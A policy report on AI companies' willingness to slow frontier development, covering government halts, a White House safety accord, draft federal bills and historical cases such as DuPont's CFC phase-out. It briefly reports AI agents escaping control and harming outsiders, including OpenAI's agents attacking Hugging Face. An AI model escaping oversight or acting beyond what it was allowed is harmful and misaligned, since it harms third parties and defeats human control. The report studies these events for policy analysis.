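Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its best products. Its revenue from everything it sold in the second quarter was $11.6 billion, which gives an upper limit on the loss:

$11.6 billion × 19 ÷ 91 ≈ $2.4 billion

The true figure must be much lower, since Anthropic could keep selling its other models. Its revenue grew by 47% in the next quarter, so a forced halt of almost three weeks did not cripple it. But Anthropic had to obey the order, so its compliance is little evidence of what Amodei would accept willingly.

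OpenAI had more choice when it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Altman may have shared the officials' fears about hacking. He had also just seen what the government did to Anthropic, so the request must have seemed close to an order. Lawfare argued in October that the voluntary system had become a licensing system in practice.

These interventions were nearly the opposite of what the leaders say they need. The government acted against one company at a time, so Anthropic's rivals could sell to its customers while Fable and Mythos were off the market. The government's orders and requests concerned who could use a model, not whether the company could train a better one. When officials improvise, a company can't tell beforehand what will get its model blocked, or whether they would treat a competitor the same way.

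### The White House accord

After a summer of escaped agents, Trump gathered the industry's leaders at the White House on 29 September. Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and ordered federal agencies to use it.) Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

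1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company deals with what they find.

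The accord controls risk the way a bank does, and it might have caught some of the failures at OpenAI, where executives dismissed staff who were worried about monitoring. Those staff could have taken their concerns to an internal team and a board committee. But the auditors examine a company's controls, not whether it should be building the model at all, so a company could pass every audit and still train the next model as fast as possible.

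The accord set no deadlines or penalties and did not require the companies to slow down. It said laws might eventually make sense, but Trump told reporters that the companies should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took this to mean that the United States would stick with self-regulation. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reported. The companies' 2023 promises to the White House were also voluntary, and they had kept only about half of them.

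Trump then created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). When it started work, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

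In early December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor, and to announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

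The deadlines make the accord more useful, because on 1 January anybody can ask each company for its auditor's name. They will also be easy to meet. Each company writes its own minimum standards, and four weeks is enough time to sign a contract with an auditor, though the auditor would hardly have time to inspect anything.

### The bill that Anthropic wrote

On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July.

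The draft required outside evaluators to assess models for catastrophic risk, but let the evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model.

The draft also gave the department little power to block a model, because the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model on sale. The draft would have overridden state laws on frontier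 AI, including SB 53 and RAISE, and prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's draft is a large retreat from June, when Amodei asked for an agency that could block a model as regulators can block a faulty aircraft. It resembles the company's position on SB 1047 in 2024, when Anthropic also preferred to keep regulators from judging its precautions in advance. In 2025 Amodei called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws "far too blunt an instrument", partly because no federal standard would have replaced them. The draft does offer a federal standard, but it is thin and rigid.

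Anthropic had reasons to fear an unchecked regulator. Within eight months, the Trump administration had declared it a supply-chain risk and taken two of its models off the market. Mowshowitz thinks the company worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. But the law could let the department block a dangerous model at once and protect the company from a vindictive official by giving it a quick appeal. Anthropic's draft would instead leave the model on sale during a lawsuit, which puts the risk of delay on the public.

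Hashim found that Anthropic's draft was better than FRONTIER on company security, and that it had ways of dealing with escaped models and the risks of automated AI research. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would probably resist limits on its internal use of models, so the draft doesn't fit the simplest account of regulatory capture either. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

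#### Amodei's five principles

Amodei made the next proposal six weeks later, in his second essay on pacing. He wants a federal law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, so that AI never does all the work, and slow the pace of the most advanced models. The first three elements would mainly let the government see what is happening inside a company. The last two would slow the company down, for example through the 60-to-90-day wait. The government could also block a model's training or internal use.

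This goes further than his June plan and much further than the leaked draft. Either Anthropic changed its position under criticism, or Amodei asks for more in his essays than his lobbyists do in Congress. The text of Anthropic's next bill should show which. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

### Three bills in Congress

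For most of 2026 Congress produced many AI bills and passed none of the important ones. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a bipartisan draft from Obernolte and Trahan in June would have overridden state laws for three years, and one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. In the Senate, John Kennedy was proposing a kill switch, Bernie Sanders a ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) found in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of them to advance.

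The bills on offer in early December are much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
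| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| How the government controls release | It sets safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a model | Every advanced model needs approval first | It can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards |
| Power to slow progress | Yes | Not its main approach | Not its main approach |

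The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for in November. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit what they put into developing new models. CAISI could also require a set amount of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them. Developers would be liable if a model harmed outsiders by doing something nobody intended, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

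Most of the bill's measures would start only 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill on the day it convenes in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. In September, Amodei warned about a swarm of agents and put the danger 6 to 12 months away, so the speed limits could start almost ten months after the end of that period.

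It is also still a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.

The SAFE AI Act is a much better test of the companies than SB 53 was. It would bind their rivals too, which removes the usual reason for refusing to slow down, and they would lose a great deal under it. Anthropic could use some of its money and political favour to help pass it. Altman and Hassabis could also support it, since both have endorsed pacing in general terms. If their lobbyists instead ask for the pacing powers to be removed, as companies did with the release bans in California and New York, it will be hard to keep believing that competition was the main obstacle to slowing down.

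### Talks with China

No American law can bind a Chinese company, and the two governments have only begun to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced an AI dialogue with China and a hotline for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither country put this agreement in a written statement.

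If that agreement is real, it belongs near the bottom of Amodei's list of possible deals, with the bans on a few obviously dangerous uses. Joint testing and a speed limit on self-improvement are further up, and neither government has announced talks on them. The Chinese government called Amodei's essay an attempt at hegemony in September but was discussing guardrails with Trump two months later, so it may be more willing to deal with a president than with the head of an American company. American companies can therefore do little about the China condition themselves, but they can stop treating it as a reason to refuse the short delays their lead already allows.

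### Would the government let them slow down together?

With President Trump's approval, the six companies agreed in the accord to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. But his administration has rejected their request for an antitrust exemption, and he opposes a slowdown. His approval would also be a poor legal defence. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that government officials had known about it and tacitly approved.

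Some state legislators have asked for what the federal government refuses. On 3 September, nine days before Amodei's first essay, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called on the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and let outsiders verify it. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) write that AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act, and that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their support weakens the complaint that a slowdown agreed between companies would have no democratic support, although five legislators can't speak for their states.

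A state might be able to require AI companies to slow down together, not just ask them to. Since *Parker v. Brown* in 1943, federal antitrust law has not applied to restrictions on competition that a state imposes, and later cases extended this to private companies that follow a clear state policy under active state supervision. California could in principle pass a law requiring frontier developers to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI, and appoint officials to supervise it. Nobody has tried this with a technology sold worldwide, and the companies would face years of litigation. Anthropic's leaked draft, which would have stopped states from regulating frontier AI, would probably have prevented such a law.

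Public opinion is moving towards the companies' stated position. A poll that Hashim and colleagues cite found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. But the next president won't take office until January 2029. Before then, the leaders would have to persuade Trump, win over enough Republicans to override him, or settle for something his administration might tolerate.

The accord gives the companies an easy way to find out what the government would tolerate. By 31 January each signatory must have minimum standards for its technical controls. Amodei could propose that all of them include a waiting period like Anthropic's, and ask the task force whether the government would object. Ferguson, who sits on the task force and runs the Federal Trade Commission, could answer for one of the two antitrust agencies. He might well object, given how suspicious he was in September. But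 the companies would then have a specific refusal to show Congress, and if they never ask, they can't fairly blame the government for stopping them.

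## What leaders in other industries did when asked to stop

Executives in other industries have already faced demands to stop selling something dangerous. The closest match to an AI company's promise to halt is a promise the chemical company DuPont made in 1975.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam, and for cleaning electronics. DuPont, which sold them as Freon, was the largest producer, with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and break down, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. Chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

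#### A promise with a vague condition

On 30 June 1975 DuPont advertised in The New York Times that it was prepared to stop production "should reputable evidence show that some fluorocarbons cause a health hazard". Just over two weeks later, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman as calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale", according to *Du Pont*, an account by the campaign group Greenpeace.

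DuPont's promise did not depend on what rivals did, so as worded it was firmer than most of what AI leaders have offered. But the company never said how much evidence would be enough to make it stop, and it decided for itself whether that condition had been met.

In the meantime DuPont opposed new rules. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better science, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Johnson Wax, one of its customers, acted first, announcing in 1975 that it would drop CFCs from its sprays, and other brands followed. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978, but European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost about 20% of the global market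 as a result. AI leaders who fear the effects of slowing down alone can point to this precedent.

DuPont's search for CFC substitutes depended on the threat of regulation. Smith (1998), a critical study of the company's ethics, reports that DuPont spent $3 million to $4 million a year on the search in the 1970s and nothing in the early 1980s, when new studies predicted less damage and the Reagan administration showed little interest in further rules. DuPont's chemists had already found several candidates, but these were either toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. When DuPont later said that it needed years to develop substitutes, it had caused part of the delay itself. AI companies could cause a similar delay if they put off designing the inspections that a pause would need.

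#### Why DuPont changed sides in 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following June, two DuPont scientists calculated that the expected growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried.

DuPont also faced a legal threat. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to act on CFCs. In a settlement, the agency agreed to decide by 1986 whether to limit American production, according to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*. A strict American law would have left European competitors free to carry on, as the aerosol ban had.

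In September 1986 DuPont endorsed a worldwide limit on CFCs, arguing that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". It said it could introduce substitutes in about five years if governments provided the incentive.

Maxwell and Briscoe think this was the real turning point, and they explain it largely by money. Ordinary CFCs had become cheap and barely profitable. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, so it could take in the same revenue from a much smaller volume:

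At 5 times the price: 1 ÷ 5 = 20% of the old volume

At 10 times the price: 1 ÷ 10 = 10% of the old volume

The substitutes also cost more to make, so profits would not have risen in proportion. But few companies had the skill to make them, which would limit competition. The gas was a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so manufacturers could absorb the increase, but they had no reason to pay it while the old, cheaper gas was still legal. DuPont needed governments to ban the old gas before it could sell the substitutes.

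European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes, much as Chinese commentators suspect Amodei of wanting to keep China behind. The Europeans dropped their opposition partly because they would profit too. The industry had fewer than six large producers, and all could expect to sell the expensive new chemicals. Amodei's plan offers Chinese developers no comparable reward.

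Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. According to a later Clinton White House summary, it required countries to freeze CFC production at 1986 levels by 1989 and halve it by 1998, but gave developing countries that used few CFCs ten more years. The treaty also restricted CFC trade with countries that did not join, so producers that obeyed the limits were less likely to lose customers to those that did not.

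#### The refusal and the reversal

On 22 February 1988 three senators wrote to ask DuPont to honour its promise from the 1970s. The chairman, Richard Heckert, repeated the promise in his reply on 4 March but said that the evidence did not yet "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, 1988). In mid-March an international panel of scientists found that the ozone layer had already thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, though it gave no date.

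A DuPont manager later told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effect that week. This may well be true, since by Maxwell and Briscoe's account the company had settled its commercial strategy 18 months earlier. The new evidence still mattered, because at the beginning of March DuPont had wanted only to limit production. DuPont's own analysis now showed that ozone destruction could more than double over the next century even under the Montreal limits, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. One executive also argued that if DuPont hesitated, rivals would announce a withdrawal first and get the credit.

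DuPont gave up remarkably little. Its CFC sales of $600 million a year were about 2% of the company's total. Smith records that CFCs earned about 3% of sales after tax in the early 1980s. If that was still true in 1988, the yearly profit at stake was small:

$600 million × 3% = $18 million

The EPA estimated the benefits of ending production at about $6.5 trillion, spread over many decades. The company had made a public promise and had little to sacrifice, but it still took almost 13 years to say it would stop.

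DuPont took several more years to stop. It was still making CFCs in 1995, although it had cut production for sale by 75% since 1986. It said governments and customers wanted it to continue because people owned a lot of equipment that needed the gas. Smith regards this as a broken promise. DuPont's defence is reasonable for a company winding down a product, but the same customers already owned this kind of equipment in 1975, when DuPont made the promise without mentioning them.

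### The biologists who stopped for seven months

Around 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, gave up a plan to put genes from an animal tumour virus into bacteria, because he and his colleagues worried about what might happen if the bacteria escaped. By 1974 other scientists were asking for plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry new genes into bacteria, and some wanted to do the experiment he had abandoned. Berg told Time's *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked".

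In April 1974 Berg met seven other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In an open letter published in *Science* on 26 July, they asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA that combines genes from different organisms). These included experiments that used tumour viruses or might make bacteria more toxic or resistant to antibiotics. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable precautions. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued detailed rules in 1976.

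These scientists stopped before anyone had been hurt, because of a danger that was only plausible. That makes the moratorium the most encouraging of the five cases for anyone who wants AI companies to act before a disaster. The request was also well designed, because it named particular experiments and promised a meeting to review them. The 2023 letter on AI asked every leading laboratory to stop training its best models for six months, and none did.

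But Berg was asking for very little. Researchers lost about seven months on a few experiments and could do other work in the meantime. They also depended on the same journals and public funders, who would probably have heard if anyone had cheated. Hardly any money was involved yet. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the patent eventually earned more than $200 million in licence fees. The biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976 and sold shares to the public in 1980. If Berg had written his letter in 1980, he would have had to persuade investors as well as colleagues.

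### The tobacco companies' "Frank Statement"

In the early 1950s, experiments on mice and studies of patients linked smoking with lung cancer. On 4 January 1954, most of the large American tobacco companies published a joint advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954). They promised to help fund research into every aspect of smoking's effects on health, and said they put people's health above every other consideration in their business. The advertisement ran in 448 newspapers in 258 cities and reached about 43 million people, according to *Failed promises of the cigarette industry and its effect on consumer misperceptions* (2002).

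The companies did not offer to sell fewer cigarettes, whatever the research found. They set up a joint research body, but the industry often withheld findings that smoking was harmful. In April 1994, forty years after the advertisement, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the main companies had deceived the public for decades.

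The tobacco companies acted differently from DuPont mostly because of money. Nearly all their business was cigarettes, and they had no safer product that smokers wanted as much. The government also put little pressure on them at first. The Surgeon General did not officially declare that smoking causes lung cancer until 1964, and the United States then required warning labels and limited advertising rather than banning cigarettes. Strong evidence of harm therefore gave the companies a reason to attack the science.

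Rival tobacco companies agreed on a message and kept to it for years because the agreement protected all of their sales. So when competing AI companies set up a joint safety body, their agreement is poor evidence of good intentions. It matters more whether the agreement requires them to give anything up.

Unlike the tobacco executives, several AI leaders publicly warn of the danger themselves. That makes it harder for them to deny the danger later, but it doesn't reduce what they would lose by stopping.

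### Facial recognition and the police

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and a Chinese company that guessed people's sex from photographs. It was wrong up to 35% of the time for darker-skinned women and less than 1% of the time for lighter-skinned men. Civil rights groups warned that police who used similar software to identify suspects would arrest innocent people, but the companies kept offering it.

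IBM, Amazon and Microsoft withdrew or restricted facial recognition within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd by a police officer. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon banned police from using its Rekognition software for a year, which it hoped would give Congress time to pass a law. On 11 June Microsoft said that it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a national law. Evidence that the technology made errors was already two years old, so the protests evidently led the companies to act when they did, and IBM's announcement made it awkward for Amazon and Microsoft to stay silent.

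Amazon, Microsoft and IBM gave up very little revenue, since all three earned nearly all their money from other things. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that one sheriff's office in Oregon, an early customer for Rekognition, paid Amazon about $7 a month for its searches. Microsoft said it had no American police departments as customers for the technology, and IBM was a minor competitor in the field.

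Their later conduct varied:

- **Amazon** extended its ban indefinitely in 2021. In January 2024 a Justice Department list showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition. Amazon denied that it had relaxed the ban and pointed out that the software does many things besides matching faces.
- **Microsoft** kept its restriction, and in 2024 it also barred American police from using its OpenAI-based cloud service for facial recognition.
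- **IBM** signed a contract worth about $70 million for a British government system that would include face matching for the police, as The Verge reported in 2023. The company said that this was not general-purpose facial recognition.

IBM made the broadest announcement, then took the contract that was most obviously hard to reconcile with it. It could defend the contract because it had ruled out only "general-purpose" facial recognition. Amazon kept its one-year ban for longer than it had promised. But the national law that Amazon and Microsoft were waiting for did not pass, and police could buy from specialists such as Clearview AI, whose whole business was facial recognition, so the three large companies' withdrawal did little to stop the technology.

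### Responsible Care, a programme without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's reputation collapsed, and in 1989 its trade association started a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, including one on preventing pollution. The codes called for continuing reductions in pollution but did not specify how large. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for doing badly, partly because antitrust rules limit how far competitors can punish one another.

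King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used the government's public records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, which covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members, and these owned roughly a third of the plants. King and Lenox compared members with non-members in four steps:

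1. They weighted 246 chemicals by how poisonous each one is.
2. They estimated how much pollution a plant of a given size and type would normally release.
3. They scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate, and combined the scores for each company.
4. They compared how quickly members and non-members improved from year to year.

Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to join the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but this test could not detect much because few companies joined or left. Neither comparison showed any sign that the programme helped. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could honestly advertise great progress that it would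 probably have made anyway.

King and Lenox suggest that membership gave polluters a "smoke screen". Outsiders could see that a company had signed the codes but could not easily tell whether it followed them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, accounted for the possibility that companies with worse problems were more likely to join. Their final estimate, published in 2013, was that membership raised a plant's pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

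The association began requiring outside certification in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that the requirement had no detectable effect on average emissions. That is discouraging for the White House accord of September 2026, which relies on outside auditors and has no penalties.

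The nuclear power industry has a more successful programme. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also inspects members' plants, but there are fewer companies, they compete less, and a government regulator can shut a reactor. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its findings to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. If evaluators embedded in AI companies could pass their findings to a regulator in the same way, a bad report would have consequences that the company could not control.

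### Which conditions went with stopping

The table compares the cases on four conditions that were all present when DuPont gave up CFCs.

| Case | Few producers | A substitute | Clear evidence of harm | Binding rules for all | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, and potentially more profitable | Yes, by 1988 | Yes, by treaty | Production ended, about 20 years after the promise |
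| Recombinant DNA | Few laboratories | Other experiments | No, only a plausible danger | No; rules for funded research came later | Everyone stopped for seven months |
| Tobacco | Yes | No | Yes, and it kept growing | Only on labels and advertising | Companies carried on and denied the harm |
| Facial recognition | Three large ones, but many specialists | Nearly all their other products | Yes, of errors | No national law | Three companies withdrew, with exceptions |
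| Responsible Care | No | Cleaner methods, at a cost | Yes, in public records | Government required reports, but nobody enforced the codes | Members did no better than others |

None of the four conditions was enough on its own. The tobacco industry had few producers and clear evidence, but having so few companies helped it coordinate its denial. The biologists stopped without clear evidence or binding rules, but they had hardly any money to lose. The CFC case is the only one in which an entire industry permanently gave up an established product. All four conditions were present, so the case doesn't show whether three would have been enough.

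These cases also cannot give the probability that an AI company would stop. People remember them because something notable happened. Suppose that campaigners ask 100 companies to stop selling a dangerous product and that 10 do. Historians might write about 8 of those 10, but only 12 of the 90 that quietly carried on:

True share that stopped: 10 ÷ 100 = 10%

Share that stopped in the history books: 8 ÷ (8 + 12) = 40%

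The error could go the other way if companies that quietly drop a product attract no attention. King and Lenox's study avoids much of this problem because it covers most of an industry and compares members with non-members. But it measures pollution, not whether companies stop making a product.

### How far AI meets them

AI comes closest to meeting the first condition, because few companies can train the best models. But CFC factories were hard to hide and expensive to copy, while a thief can copy a model's weights in hours, and some Chinese developers release theirs for free.

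AI companies would have a much harder time finding a substitute than DuPont did. DuPont's chemists had identified possible replacements before the company agreed to stop. Nobody has shown how to build a superintelligence that is known to be safe, so the nearest substitute for a company's next model is the one it already sells. If Amodei is right that customers use only 5% or 10% of the technology's possible value, selling that model could be a good business for years. But its price would probably fall, because a frozen model gets easier to match every month. DuPont's new gases kept their price up because they were harder to make than the old ones.

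A law could change this by letting companies sell only models that had passed demanding tests. Those models would bring a higher price, as DuPont's new chemicals did. David Sacks would call this a reward for regulatory capture, and he would be partly right, because DuPont and its large competitors did gain an advantage over small producers. But the treaty still protected the ozone layer.

DuPont also barely needed CFCs, which made stopping easier. Alphabet and Meta are in a somewhat similar position because both earn most of their money from advertising, though they expect AI to transform that business. Anthropic and OpenAI are more like the tobacco companies, because AI is nearly everything they sell. A permanent halt would take away a far larger share of their business than DuPont gave up, so DuPont's example gives little reason to expect them to accept one. A temporary halt that let them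 keep selling current models would be easier to accept.

The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can escape and do harm that nobody asked for, but it did not measure catastrophic risk in the way that the 1988 report measured ozone loss. However, governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly linked the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine. Proof of this link mattered more for the later decision to end production completely. So the present evidence could be enough to justify a limit on AI progress even if it is not enough to justify a permanent ban.

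Time is a greater difficulty. Ozone loss was gradual enough for the world to survive DuPont's 13-year delay. By Amodei's estimate, there may be only months to act on AI. Much of the evidence about AI is also inside the companies, whereas independent scientists could measure the ozone layer. Evaluators with the right to publish their findings would help with this second problem.

AI is furthest from meeting the last condition. No government or treaty limits how fast companies can improve their models. DuPont began to support a treaty before one existed, when it expected strict American rules that would not apply to its foreign competitors. AI leaders face a weaker version of that threat, because the bills now before Congress would need the signature of a president who opposes a slowdown. If Congress or California came close to passing a strict law, Amodei and Altman would have the same commercial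 reason as DuPont to press Washington for an agreement with other countries.
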